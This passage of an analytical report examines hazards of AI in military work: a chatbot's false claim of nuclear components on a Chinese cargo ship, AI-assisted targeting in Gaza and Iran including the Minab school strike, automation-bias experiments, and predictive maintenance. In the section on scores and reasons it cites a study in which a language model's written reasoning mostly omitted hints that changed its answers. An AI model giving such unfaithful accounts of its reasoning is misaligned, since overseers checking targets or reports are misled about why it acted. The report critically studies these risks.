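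The Korean team acknowledges that STPA may miss events outside the control structure that analysts have drawn, and that data from real autonomous ships are extremely scarce. The team expected the code to be voluntary from 2026 and mandatory by 2032 under the main convention on safety at sea, which exempts warships. A navy could still use the list of scenarios, but it would also have to consider an enemy who waits for fog and then jams the link.

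### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They relied on four unnamed sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

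The error began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot drew on public information and secret signals intelligence, and answered that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this answer up as a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military.

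Commanders treated the AI-generated report like any other. All four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

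Much of this remains unconfirmed. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. (TechRadar's own headline says that the report put "nuclear arms" on the ship, when it had described components. Details can grow in retelling without a chatbot.)

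Accounts of the CNN story also disagree about how the secret data reached the chatbot. Most say the chatbot combined the secret and public information, which suggests it had access to government files. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed it both. If the analyst entered secret data into a commercial chatbot on an open network, the incident was also a security breach. The type of product may matter less for the error itself, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

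The public facts don't show whether the error was a hallucination, as several outlets call it. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which food packers and uranium enrichment plants both use. A chatbot might invent a link to a weapons programme, or it might give too much weight to a real but innocent link in the signals intelligence. Engineers would respond differently to these faults. Citations might expose an invented link but would make an overrated one look better supported.

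People have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. The claim caused lasting resentment in China. False intelligence about cargo is an old hazard, so the chatbot can't be the whole explanation for the events of 2026.

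The chatbot probably made the mistake easier and quicker to produce. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts pressure on analysts to publish faster, The Indian Express reports. Several sources also said younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Different parts of the government use different tools, and officials said there is no single standard for checking their output, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

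These are organisational faults, and they support the view that how AI is used matters more than what kind it is. But the breadth of the tools also played a part. One analyst could apparently use general-purpose tools to interpret a manifest, combine it with secret intelligence and write the report, without anyone having built or tested a system for identifying nuclear cargo. With narrow AI, somebody would have had to build such a system first, which would at least have given engineers a chance to check how often it was wrong.

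The standard hazard categories fit this case poorly. A boarding is deliberate, so it isn't a mishap under the American definition, although an accidental shooting during it would be. If nobody had been hurt and nothing had been damaged, the severity scale would not have covered the boarding, even if it had caused a crisis between two nuclear powers.

### USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had been in the air for about seven minutes. The ship's crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

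The cruiser's Aegis combat system, which used conventional software and not a trained model, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and that its transponder was sending a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending. The displays showed its altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare successive readings in the middle of a battle. An operator also mistakenly associated a military code with the airliner, probably from the signal of another aircraft at the airport the airliner had left. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

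The *Vincennes* crew misread largely correct data in 1988, while the commanders in 2026 correctly read a false report on the Chinese ship. An officer on the *Vincennes* could have discovered the mistake by comparing two altitude readings a few seconds apart. Rereading the 2026 report would only have made a commander surer of the wrong conclusion, because the evidence against it was in the underlying intelligence.

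The two cases therefore call for different remedies. On the *Vincennes*, an arrow showing that the airliner was climbing might have saved it. The boarding team's report needed to state the source of its central claim, for example "a chatbot identified the cargo; nobody has checked the manifest". Training crews to stay calm and trust their data would have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, but not a boarding team with a false report.

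The time available also made a difference. The crew of the *Vincennes* had minutes to decide during a fight, while the officials in 2026 had time to check the underlying intelligence, although how much time is not public. If the same false claim had reached a ship's captain as a warning about an approaching vessel, there might have been no time to check it.

### Visible and hidden errors

When one drone boat stopped and another ran over it, everyone nearby could see that something had gone wrong, and the physical harm was limited to the vessels involved. The false report, by contrast, looked exactly like a true one and could reach any number of readers at once. The harm it could cause depended on how two governments reacted to a boarding.

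Hidden errors are also harder to count than collisions, which leave a damaged hull and often a video. A false report is counted only if somebody catches it. One of CNN's sources said that AI hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. If, for example, officials knew of four such reports and their checks caught one in five, there would have been about 20 in total, and about 16 would still be in the files as fact.

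The kind of AI explains at most part of the difference. The boats failed during trials, with engineers watching, while the report failed in a war. The boats' software moved vessels, whereas the chatbot supplied false information, which a narrow classifier trained to read manifests could also have supplied. Narrow systems can also fail without visible signs, as the autopilot does when a false satellite signal leads it out of the channel.

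Navigation errors can also cause diplomatic incidents. In January 2016, Iran detained ten American sailors after navigational mistakes took their two boats into its waters. Securing their release the next day took several calls from the American secretary of state to his Iranian counterpart. An uncrewed boat with a false position could also stray into Iranian waters, with no sailor aboard to notice that the coast was on the wrong side or to explain the mistake to the Iranians.

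## Targeting: does human approval contain the error?

Officials could call off the boarding of the Chinese cargo ship because somebody checked the intelligence in time. Nobody can undo an air strike after the weapon has hit, so armed forces that use AI in targeting have a person approve each attack first. How many errors that person stops depends on what they can see, how long they have to decide and whether they have information that the machine lacks.

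### From detection to damage assessment

American doctrine divides an attack on a target into six steps. The errors in the table are invented examples, except the estimate that omits people without phones, which comes from the Israeli algorithm described earlier.

| Step | Narrow systems | General-purpose models | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a possible target | Mark vehicles in drone video | Search reports and intercepted calls | A bus labelled as a launcher; a mistranslated phrase |
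| Fix its identity and place | Match a radio signal to a location | Merge reports into an account of who uses a building | The wrong house; an old record treated as current |
| Track it | Follow a truck from frame to frame | Summarise a day's movements | A switch to a similar truck under a bridge; a missing stop at a clinic |
| Target: choose a weapon and approve the attack | Estimate how many civilians are nearby | Rank targets and draft options | People without phones left out; a convincing but false reason for a high rank |
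| Engage | Steer a missile in its last seconds | Little public evidence of use | The seeker locks on to the wrong vehicle |
| Assess the damage | Compare images from before and after | Draft the report | Civilians under rubble missed; the original claim about the building repeated as a finding |

Devitt (2022) sorts targeting AI by the mental work it takes over: perceiving, remembering, understanding, imagining and reasoning. An analyst checking an object label, a perceiving task, may only have to look at the picture. To check a model's answer about the rules of engagement, an expert has to read the documents the model drew on. If software combines heat images, locations and past movements into a theory about who is meeting in a house, the person checking it has to know when such combinations tend to go wrong. Narrow systems mostly take over perceiving. Language models can attempt all five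 kinds of work, so their output usually takes longer to check.

### A million people and 18,900 flags

Suppose an army screens a city of 1,000,000 people, of whom 1 per cent are combatants. Its software flags 90 per cent of the combatants and, by mistake, 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
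| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

The probability that a flagged person is a combatant is 9,000 / 18,900, or about 48 per cent. The supplier could truthfully advertise that the software clears 99 per cent of civilians, even though most of the people it flags are civilians. The patrol ship's classifier had the same problem because hostile boats were rare.

An army can make the list more accurate by improving the software or narrowing the search. If developers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, the software would flag 990 civilians and the list would be 90 per cent correct. If analysts first narrowed the search to 100,000 people, including all 10,000 combatants, the original software would flag 900 civilians and the list would be 91 per cent correct.

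A second check with the same error rates would leave 8,100 combatants and 99 civilians, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's, which they may not be. A man who delivers food to fighters can look like a fighter in phone records, and another algorithm that uses the same records would probably flag him again.

A person can also do the second check. To make the original list 95 per cent correct without removing any combatants from it, reviewers would have to reject about 9,430 of the 9,900 false flags. They could hardly do that by rereading the data that produced the flags.

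### Lavender and the Gospel

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to list suspected militants and another, the Gospel, to recommend buildings and other sites as targets. Both are narrow AI as defined here, because each does one kind of task. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously in 2024 to two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call.

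According to the officers, Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men, and the army approved its wide use after a check of a sample found it 90 per cent accurate. If that means nine in ten of the men in the sample were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. The published accounts don't give the sample size or explain how the army determined whether each man was a militant. With a sample of 200, for example, the true figure could be anywhere between about 85 and 94 per cent. The 90 per cent figure would also apply only to the threshold in use at the time, because a lower threshold adds weaker cases to the list.

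One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days, compared with about 18 years at an hour per name. Another officer defended the practice, saying that a junior militant did not justify more of an analyst's time in a war. He was accepting a known error rate to save labour, and a safety engineer would expect a senior official to sign off on that risk.

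The best-known figures for the Gospel come from Aviv Kohavi, who headed the army until 2023. He said the targeting division that used it produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, compared with 50 a year in Gaza previously. Another account attributes only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in that 11-day war to the Gospel, or about 18 a day. Kohavi may have been counting all the division's targets, including those produced without the Gospel.

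A report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a research group that favours close military ties with Israel, found a flaw in the Gospel's data. The army had kept records of what analysts judged to be targets but thrown away records of what they examined and rejected. A model trained on such data has few examples to learn from of suspicious-looking buildings that turned out to be harmless, and without such examples its developers can't measure its false-alarm rate.

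The army denies much of this. It says that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a database that ranks or marks people can work as a target list if the officers who use it have no time to check other evidence. The army could support its account by publishing how many of Lavender's names its analysts rejected.

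### Maven and its use of Claude

America's Maven Smart System contains both kinds of AI. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 and used machine learning to find objects in drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees revolted, and Palantir became the main supplier, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026).

Maven now does more than label video. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises an account by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, of what the system did in that war. Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed directions of attack and munitions.

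The older, narrow part of Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times recounts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. An analyst who accepted every label would be faster than one working alone, but less accurate. Newer versions may do better.

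Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did within Maven. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scans and summarises documents, and Maven uses the results. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also reports that Claude suggested targets. Both descriptions could be true if other software used Claude's summaries to rank targets. The difference matters for a hazard analysis because a reader must miss an error in a summary before it can affect targeting, whereas a wrongly nominated target is already on the list for attack.

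Kane and Chaudhry put the campaign's total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. They also cite a claim that Maven has raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a day. If a careful check of each target took half an hour, checking 5,000 would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 people working eight-hour shifts.

Il Foglio reports that the Pentagon has since replaced Anthropic with OpenAI as a supplier for Maven. Whatever the staff learned about Claude's typical mistakes may not apply to the new model.

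### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. A July letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) put the toll at 175 or more, about 120 of them children. By October the usual figure was more than 150, including at least 123 children.

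The Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for months by then, but advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public knows its findings mainly through officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, so even the findings in the table are second-hand.

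| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Missile fragments and a preliminary US assessment | Well supported |
| The targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Officials; satellite images show that the site had changed | Well supported |
| An analyst noted the changes in 2019, in a system not connected to that database | Officials | Reported finding |
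| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Officials | Reported finding |
| Some staff relied on Maven to notice outdated intelligence | Officials | Reported finding |
| Maven malfunctioned | No public evidence; Palantir denies fault | Not established |
| Maven or Claude chose the school | Inference from reports about the whole campaign | Not established |

Satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the military compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. People reviewed the building again after 2019, but nobody updated the main database.

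The target then went through several more human checks. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which follows Bloomberg's account, lists intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. If each of these five groups had an independent one-in-two chance of noticing the mistake, it would get past all of them once in 32 times. But they apparently all started from one database entry and had high confidence in it, so the later checks added little. For example, a lawyer can correctly answer whether the army may attack a Revolutionary Guard base without finding out that the site is a school.

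In March, Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed people rather than AI. They said the compound had probably been on a target list analysts had built over decades. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. This arrangement uses the software only where a person already has doubts, and the reviewers had little reason to doubt the entry for the school.

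Bloomberg later also reported that the record was outdated, but gave AI a part in the failure. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. If both statements are true, each side left the check to the other, and Maven could have contributed to the deaths without any software error. An engineer using STPA could classify this as a missing control action, since nobody had the job of comparing the record with recent images.

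Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. One person familiar with it said it had already found some anomalies. There are no public figures on how many it misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

Staffing also played a part. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that the administration had ended the wider programme in 2025. Current and former officials told her that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. The order for a huge opening attack then left a few days to assess more than 1,000 targets.

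Iran's representative told the UN Security Council on 24 November that the United States had used Maven and Claude to rank targets and provide coordinates in its operations on 28 February, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). He cited published reports, so his statement adds no new evidence about the school. A UN-backed mission had earlier found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the mission's report. The mission's finding concerns US responsibility and does not depend on what the software did.

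### Experiments on automation bias

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were also concerned about software that only recommends targets, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover if the software isn't part of a weapon. Researchers can test part of the claim about human approval by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

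Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest early study with a military theme, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first choice, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse. However, the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

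Another 2024 study, by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested a task closer to a decision to kill. More than 500 people briefly saw aerial images of people marked as enemies or allies, then had to identify each from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. If reviewers in the city example let through two thirds of the false flags, 6,600 civilians would stay on the list.

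More recent experiments have used language models, though not for targeting. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who received unaltered advice. Professional skill and training in AI didn't fully protect them, although 44 people is a small sample.

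Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people, some of whom could consult a chatbot. Compared with working without the chatbot, accuracy in the first experiment was about 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback did not remove the effect. These figures also explain why armies adopt such tools, because if the chatbot is right nine times in ten, people who use it do about 21 points better on average. But they do worse in the cases where they were supposed to catch its errors.

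None of these experiments measured officers choosing real targets. Officers may be more careful because the stakes are higher, or less careful because they are tired and have hundreds of targets to review. An army could test this by adding a few known false targets to its exercises.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its software followed rules that engineers had written, so neither accident involved a trained model.

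On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

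After that accident, American crews kept their launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before a missile could launch. This safeguard failed on 2 April, as Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018). A false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, and an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to readiness. He did not order them to fire, and he did not know that the battery, which was in automatic mode, would fire as soon as the launchers were ready. The battery fired and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

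Such accidents were likely because allied flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged nine enemy missiles. Misidentifying even one flight in 10,000 would have produced about four errors. The board also observed that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. Trained crews were present and formally in control, but they did not stop either shot.

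### Would people do better alone?

People made the kind of mistake that led to Minab long before Maven existed. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had worked out the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had watched a man's car for hours and mistaken his water containers for explosives.

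Software might have prevented some of these deaths. Reuters found the Minab school in a scan of Iranian business listings, as Albergotti notes, and a general-purpose model could run such a search for every target on a list without the boredom a person might feel after the first 200. Devitt argues that well-designed teams of people and AI could make it easier to obey the laws of war, but warns that systems will fail to protect schools and hospitals if engineers spend most of their effort on classifying military targets and little on classifying these sites.

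Albergotti compares targeting AI with self-driving cars, which he says have occasional horrific accidents but far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Khlaaf and Myers West object to such comparisons because they think safety concerns the harm a system does while attempting its task, not how well it replaces a person. They add that research on self-driving cars has shown how misleading human benchmarks can be. They are right that a system isn't safe enough just because it outperforms people. But a commander who is going to attack either way has to choose between two ways of selecting targets, and that choice requires comparing them.

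The comparison has to include the number of attacks as well as the error rate. Suppose analysts working alone approve 100 strikes a day, of which 1 per cent hit the wrong place. If AI halves the error rate but lets them approve 340 a day, wrong strikes rise from 1 to 1.7 a day. Albergotti raises this possibility too.

A fair test would use old target files, including some with outdated records, for which it is now known whether each target was valid. An army would assign the files at random to teams with and without AI, and give both the deadlines of a real campaign. It would count how many protected sites each team approved, how many real targets each rejected and how long each took. A third group would use AI but have as much time per target as the unaided teams, to show whether errors came from the software or the speed.

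If unaided teams approved 5 per cent of the protected sites and AI halved that rate, such a test would need about 900 protected sites in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Staff who already process 1,000 targets in a few days could manage that. The 60 and 84 per cent figures for Maven cannot replace this test because they compare software alone with analysts alone, and nobody proposes to use the software alone.

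### Scores and reasons

A classifier gives each target a confidence score, and an army can check those scores against what the targets turned out to be. Suppose the army collects 1,000 past detections that the classifier scored as about 90 per cent likely to be launchers. If about 900 were launchers, the score is reliable in those conditions. If only 600 were, officers can treat a score of 90 per cent as 60 per cent until developers correct it.

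The reliability of the accuracy record depends on the damage assessments behind it. If staff record every man killed in a strike as a militant unless somebody proves otherwise, the system will look almost perfectly accurate, and a model retrained on those records will repeat its mistakes with more confidence. Minab's entry in the database would have counted as a correct identification until somebody looked at the school.

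A language model can also give reasons, which are harder to test against a record. It might write that a building is a headquarters because guards stand at the gate and vehicles arrive at night. Both could also be true of a hospital. An officer who confirms these details has not checked the conclusion, but may feel surer of it.

A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to change its answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time. That model is old, and later ones may disclose hints more often. Similarly, a targeting model could rank a building highly because an earlier report called it a base, but give its walls and antennas as the reason.

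Kane and Chaudhry worry that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates will lead operators to defer too much. They cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The questions were deliberately difficult and the models answered from memory, so the rate should be lower for a model that works from supplied files. Developers can ask a language model to give its confidence as a percentage and record how often it is right, but they would need a separate record for each kind of question.

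An officer with 20 seconds can compare a score with a threshold that somebody else has tested. Tracing a paragraph of reasons back to its sources takes much longer, and he may believe the paragraph before he finishes checking it.

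## Logistics: is support work a low-hazard use?

Supply software doesn't control weapons, and staff can reverse most of its errors by cancelling an order or returning the goods. If it orders 500 oil filters too many, the army loses money and shelf space. A supply clerk also often has a day to check a recommendation, whereas a targeting officer may have 20 seconds. An armed force that wants to learn how AI behaves could sensibly start with supply work.

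However, supply errors can stay hidden for years. In 2006 the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) sent Taiwan four nose-cone fuse assemblies for nuclear missiles instead of the helicopter batteries it had ordered, and the Pentagon did not realise this until 2008. People made that mistake without AI, and nobody was hurt. Software can also spread an error further than a clerk who misreads the part number on one order, because a wrong number in a program's tables affects every order for that part wherever the program runs.

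### From vibration to forecast

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit of how the American services maintain their weapons, uses a tyre to explain three approaches. Mechanics can replace the tyre after it bursts (reactive maintenance), every 30,000 miles or three years whatever its condition (preventive maintenance), or when it seems likely to fail soon, based on sensor data and past records (predictive maintenance). Predictive maintenance often uses narrow AI, but it can also use simpler statistics.

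The forecast for an engine bearing starts with a sensor that measures vibration. A cracked bearing knocks each time a ball rolls over the crack, which adds vibration at a particular frequency. Software measures the strength of the vibration at that frequency and records it as a single reading. A model trained on the records of earlier engines then estimates how long the bearing will last.

Suppose healthy engines have a reading of about 4.0 and bearings fail at about 7.0. At three checks, ten flying hours apart, one engine's reading is 4.6, 5.2 and 5.8. The reading is rising by 0.6 every ten hours and is now 1.2 below the failure level, so the model forecasts failure in 20 hours. The software alerts the mechanics when a forecast falls to 20 hours, and they replace the bearing.

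Now suppose that 20 engines in a fleet of 1,000 develop this fault each year. Fixed inspections used to find 18 of them in time, and the model finds 19. A commander might stop the inspections, which would save a great deal of work and apparently halve the number of missed faults. (One year's result is weak evidence for this. Finding 19 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate of anywhere from 75 to 99.9 per cent.)

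Then a supplier updates the sensors, and every reading drops by 2.5. The engine that should read 5.8 now reads 3.3, so the model forecasts failure in about 62 hours instead of 20. When the bearing fails, the reading is 4.5 and the forecast is still about 42 hours. If the other faults develop at a similar speed, the model misses all 20 faults, while the mechanics' screen shows 1,000 healthy engines. An upward shift of 2.5 would have set off alarms at the slightest rise in a reading, and mechanics would have complained within days.

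If the commander had kept them, the inspections would still have found 18 of the 20 faults. Inspections alone miss two faults every year. The model alone misses one in a normal year and all 20 in a year with a bad update, so it misses more on average if more than about one year in 19 has a bad update.

The fleet's managers might not notice the problem quickly. One engine failure is weak evidence of a problem, because the model misses about one fault a year even when it works properly. Three failures in eight weeks should alarm them, since a working model would miss that many in only about one eight-week period in 2,000. But if ten squadrons fly these engines, the failures will probably be spread across different squadrons, and somebody will have to combine the records to notice them. A much faster check is to track the fleet's average reading, which would have fallen from about 4.0 to 1.5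 on the day of the update.

### Audited evidence on predictive maintenance

The services gave GAO several examples of success. Sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours, and an Army commander said this may have saved two lives. The Navy and Marine Corps replaced faulty bearings and other parts on H-1 helicopters, and estimated that this avoided 29 emergency landings. Monitoring on a Marine Corps truck found a serious fault that the dashboard warning light had not shown.

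These examples are plausible, but the services reported them themselves, and nobody can confirm that an accident would otherwise have happened. GAO noted that the examples came from limited experience. Army officials acknowledged that they lacked the measures and historical data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness.

The examples also provide little evidence of what happens when forecasts replace inspections. In 2022 the Army, Navy and Marine Corps did not regularly use forecasts to postpone scheduled maintenance on any aircraft. They mostly used forecasts alongside existing checks, which is safer than replacing them. The Navy did use forecasts to adjust how often it maintained some H-1 parts, including main rotor gearboxes, and estimated that this saved $100 million over five years. The DoD Inspector General had planned to check in 2022 whether predictive maintenance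 met its cost and availability goals, but found that the services had not fully introduced it, so the Inspector General audited their progress instead.

Seven of GAO's 16 recommendations were still open in January 2026, the date of its latest published updates. In six of the seven, GAO asks the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps to set measurable goals for predictive maintenance or to monitor its results. Only the Navy had done both. The other three services may therefore have trouble noticing a fault like the one in the sensor update. GAO doesn't say in the updates whether any service has since cut back its inspections.

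Newer tools make this question more pressing. Marine Corps squadrons that fly the Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft, are getting an AI tool to improve readiness after lawmakers questioned the aircraft's plummeting readiness rates (Seck, 2026, *Marine Corps Osprey squadrons get AI tool to boost readiness rates*). The Marine Corps also chose SteerBridge Strategies in October 2026 to develop failure-prediction tools, according to the Greek news report *Οι Αμερικανοί πεζοναύτες αξιοποιούν την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για πρόβλεψη βλαβών σε αεροσκάφη* (madata.gr). Developers have used data from F-35 fighters and KC-130J transports, and the Marines plan a trial in Arizona. The tools are supposed to support technicians and inspectors, not replace them.

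According to the same report, a Marine general named accuracy of nearly 90 per cent as a benchmark for such tools. This is a target, not a result, and it could mislead. In the fleet of 1,000 engines, a model that never raised an alarm would be correct for 980 engines, making it 98 per cent accurate while missing every fault. GAO cites an airline that says more than 95 per cent of its maintenance alerts are valid, but that figure excludes faults that produced no alert. A buyer needs to know what share of real faults the model finds, and how early it finds them.

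The measured share may be too high. Wood and colleagues warn of survivor bias in maintenance data, because a catastrophic failure often destroys both the aircraft and its records. The model then learns mainly from faults that didn't destroy the aircraft. Its developers will probably test it on the same kind of fault, so the test won't reveal this gap in its training.

A better forecast of equipment failure helps only if mechanics and crews act on it. In November 2023 a US Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan after a gearbox failed, killing all eight people aboard. Investigators found that the crew had continued the flight despite several warnings of metal chips in the gearbox oil.

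### Peacetime data and wartime demand

A demand forecast estimates how many parts, rations or shells units will need, usually from past use. It works best when the future resembles the past. GE Aerospace has a Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) contract to forecast parts demand for the engine of the Air Force's T-38 training aircraft, according to ExecutiveBiz's *GE Aerospace Secures DLA Contract for J85 Engine Readiness*. Training schedules tend to change slowly, so past demand should be a fairly good guide.

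Wartime demand is much harder to forecast. At times in 2022, Ukraine fired 5,000 to 7,000 artillery shells a day, while American factories made about 14,000 a month, enough for two to three days. Human planners had set that production rate, but a model trained on the same peacetime records would have had no better basis for its forecast.

Long delivery times make a wrong forecast more serious. MeriTalk reports waits of two to five years for some weapon parts. Suppose a fleet uses 120 fuel pumps a year in peacetime, new pumps take three years to arrive, and the warehouse holds 360. If a war triples the use of pumps, the stock lasts one year. Pumps ordered on the first day of the war arrive two years after the stock runs out, too late to correct the error.

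A shortage mainly threatens the mission, but it also creates a hazard if crews keep flying with worn pumps because they have no others.

Brigadier General Kevin Cotman, who leads DLA's distribution arm, sees AI as a way to prepare for surges in demand, according to ExecutiveGov's *DLA Director Mark Simerly Discusses AI in Military Logistics* (2026). But peacetime records lack such surges. Planners can forecast better from planned activity. If the fleet uses one pump per 500 flying hours and expects to fly 180,000 hours, it will need 360 pumps. This still assumes that pumps wear out at the same rate in a desert war as in peacetime and that the enemy doesn't destroy the warehouse.

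Supply records often count the parts a depot issued rather than the parts units wanted. If a depot has no pumps for six months, its records show that it issued none. A model trained on those records may forecast lower demand and recommend a smaller order, which makes the next shortage more likely.

Commanders may also use the same forecast differently in wartime. Wood and colleagues point out that commanders in a war of attrition may choose to give only basic maintenance to an aircraft they expect to lose soon. A model trained on peacetime schedules would keep recommending parts for it.

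DLA wanted its planning with the services to be 85 per cent accurate by September 2026, according to DVIDS's *DLA Troop Support begins journey to predictive data with AI integration* (2026). An average like this can hide serious errors, because forecasts might be right for socks and bandages but wrong for a pump whose shortage would ground a fleet. The agency's Troop Support branch also aims to eliminate paper and other analogue processes. That should prevent many clerical errors, but it could also leave no clerk to question an odd order.

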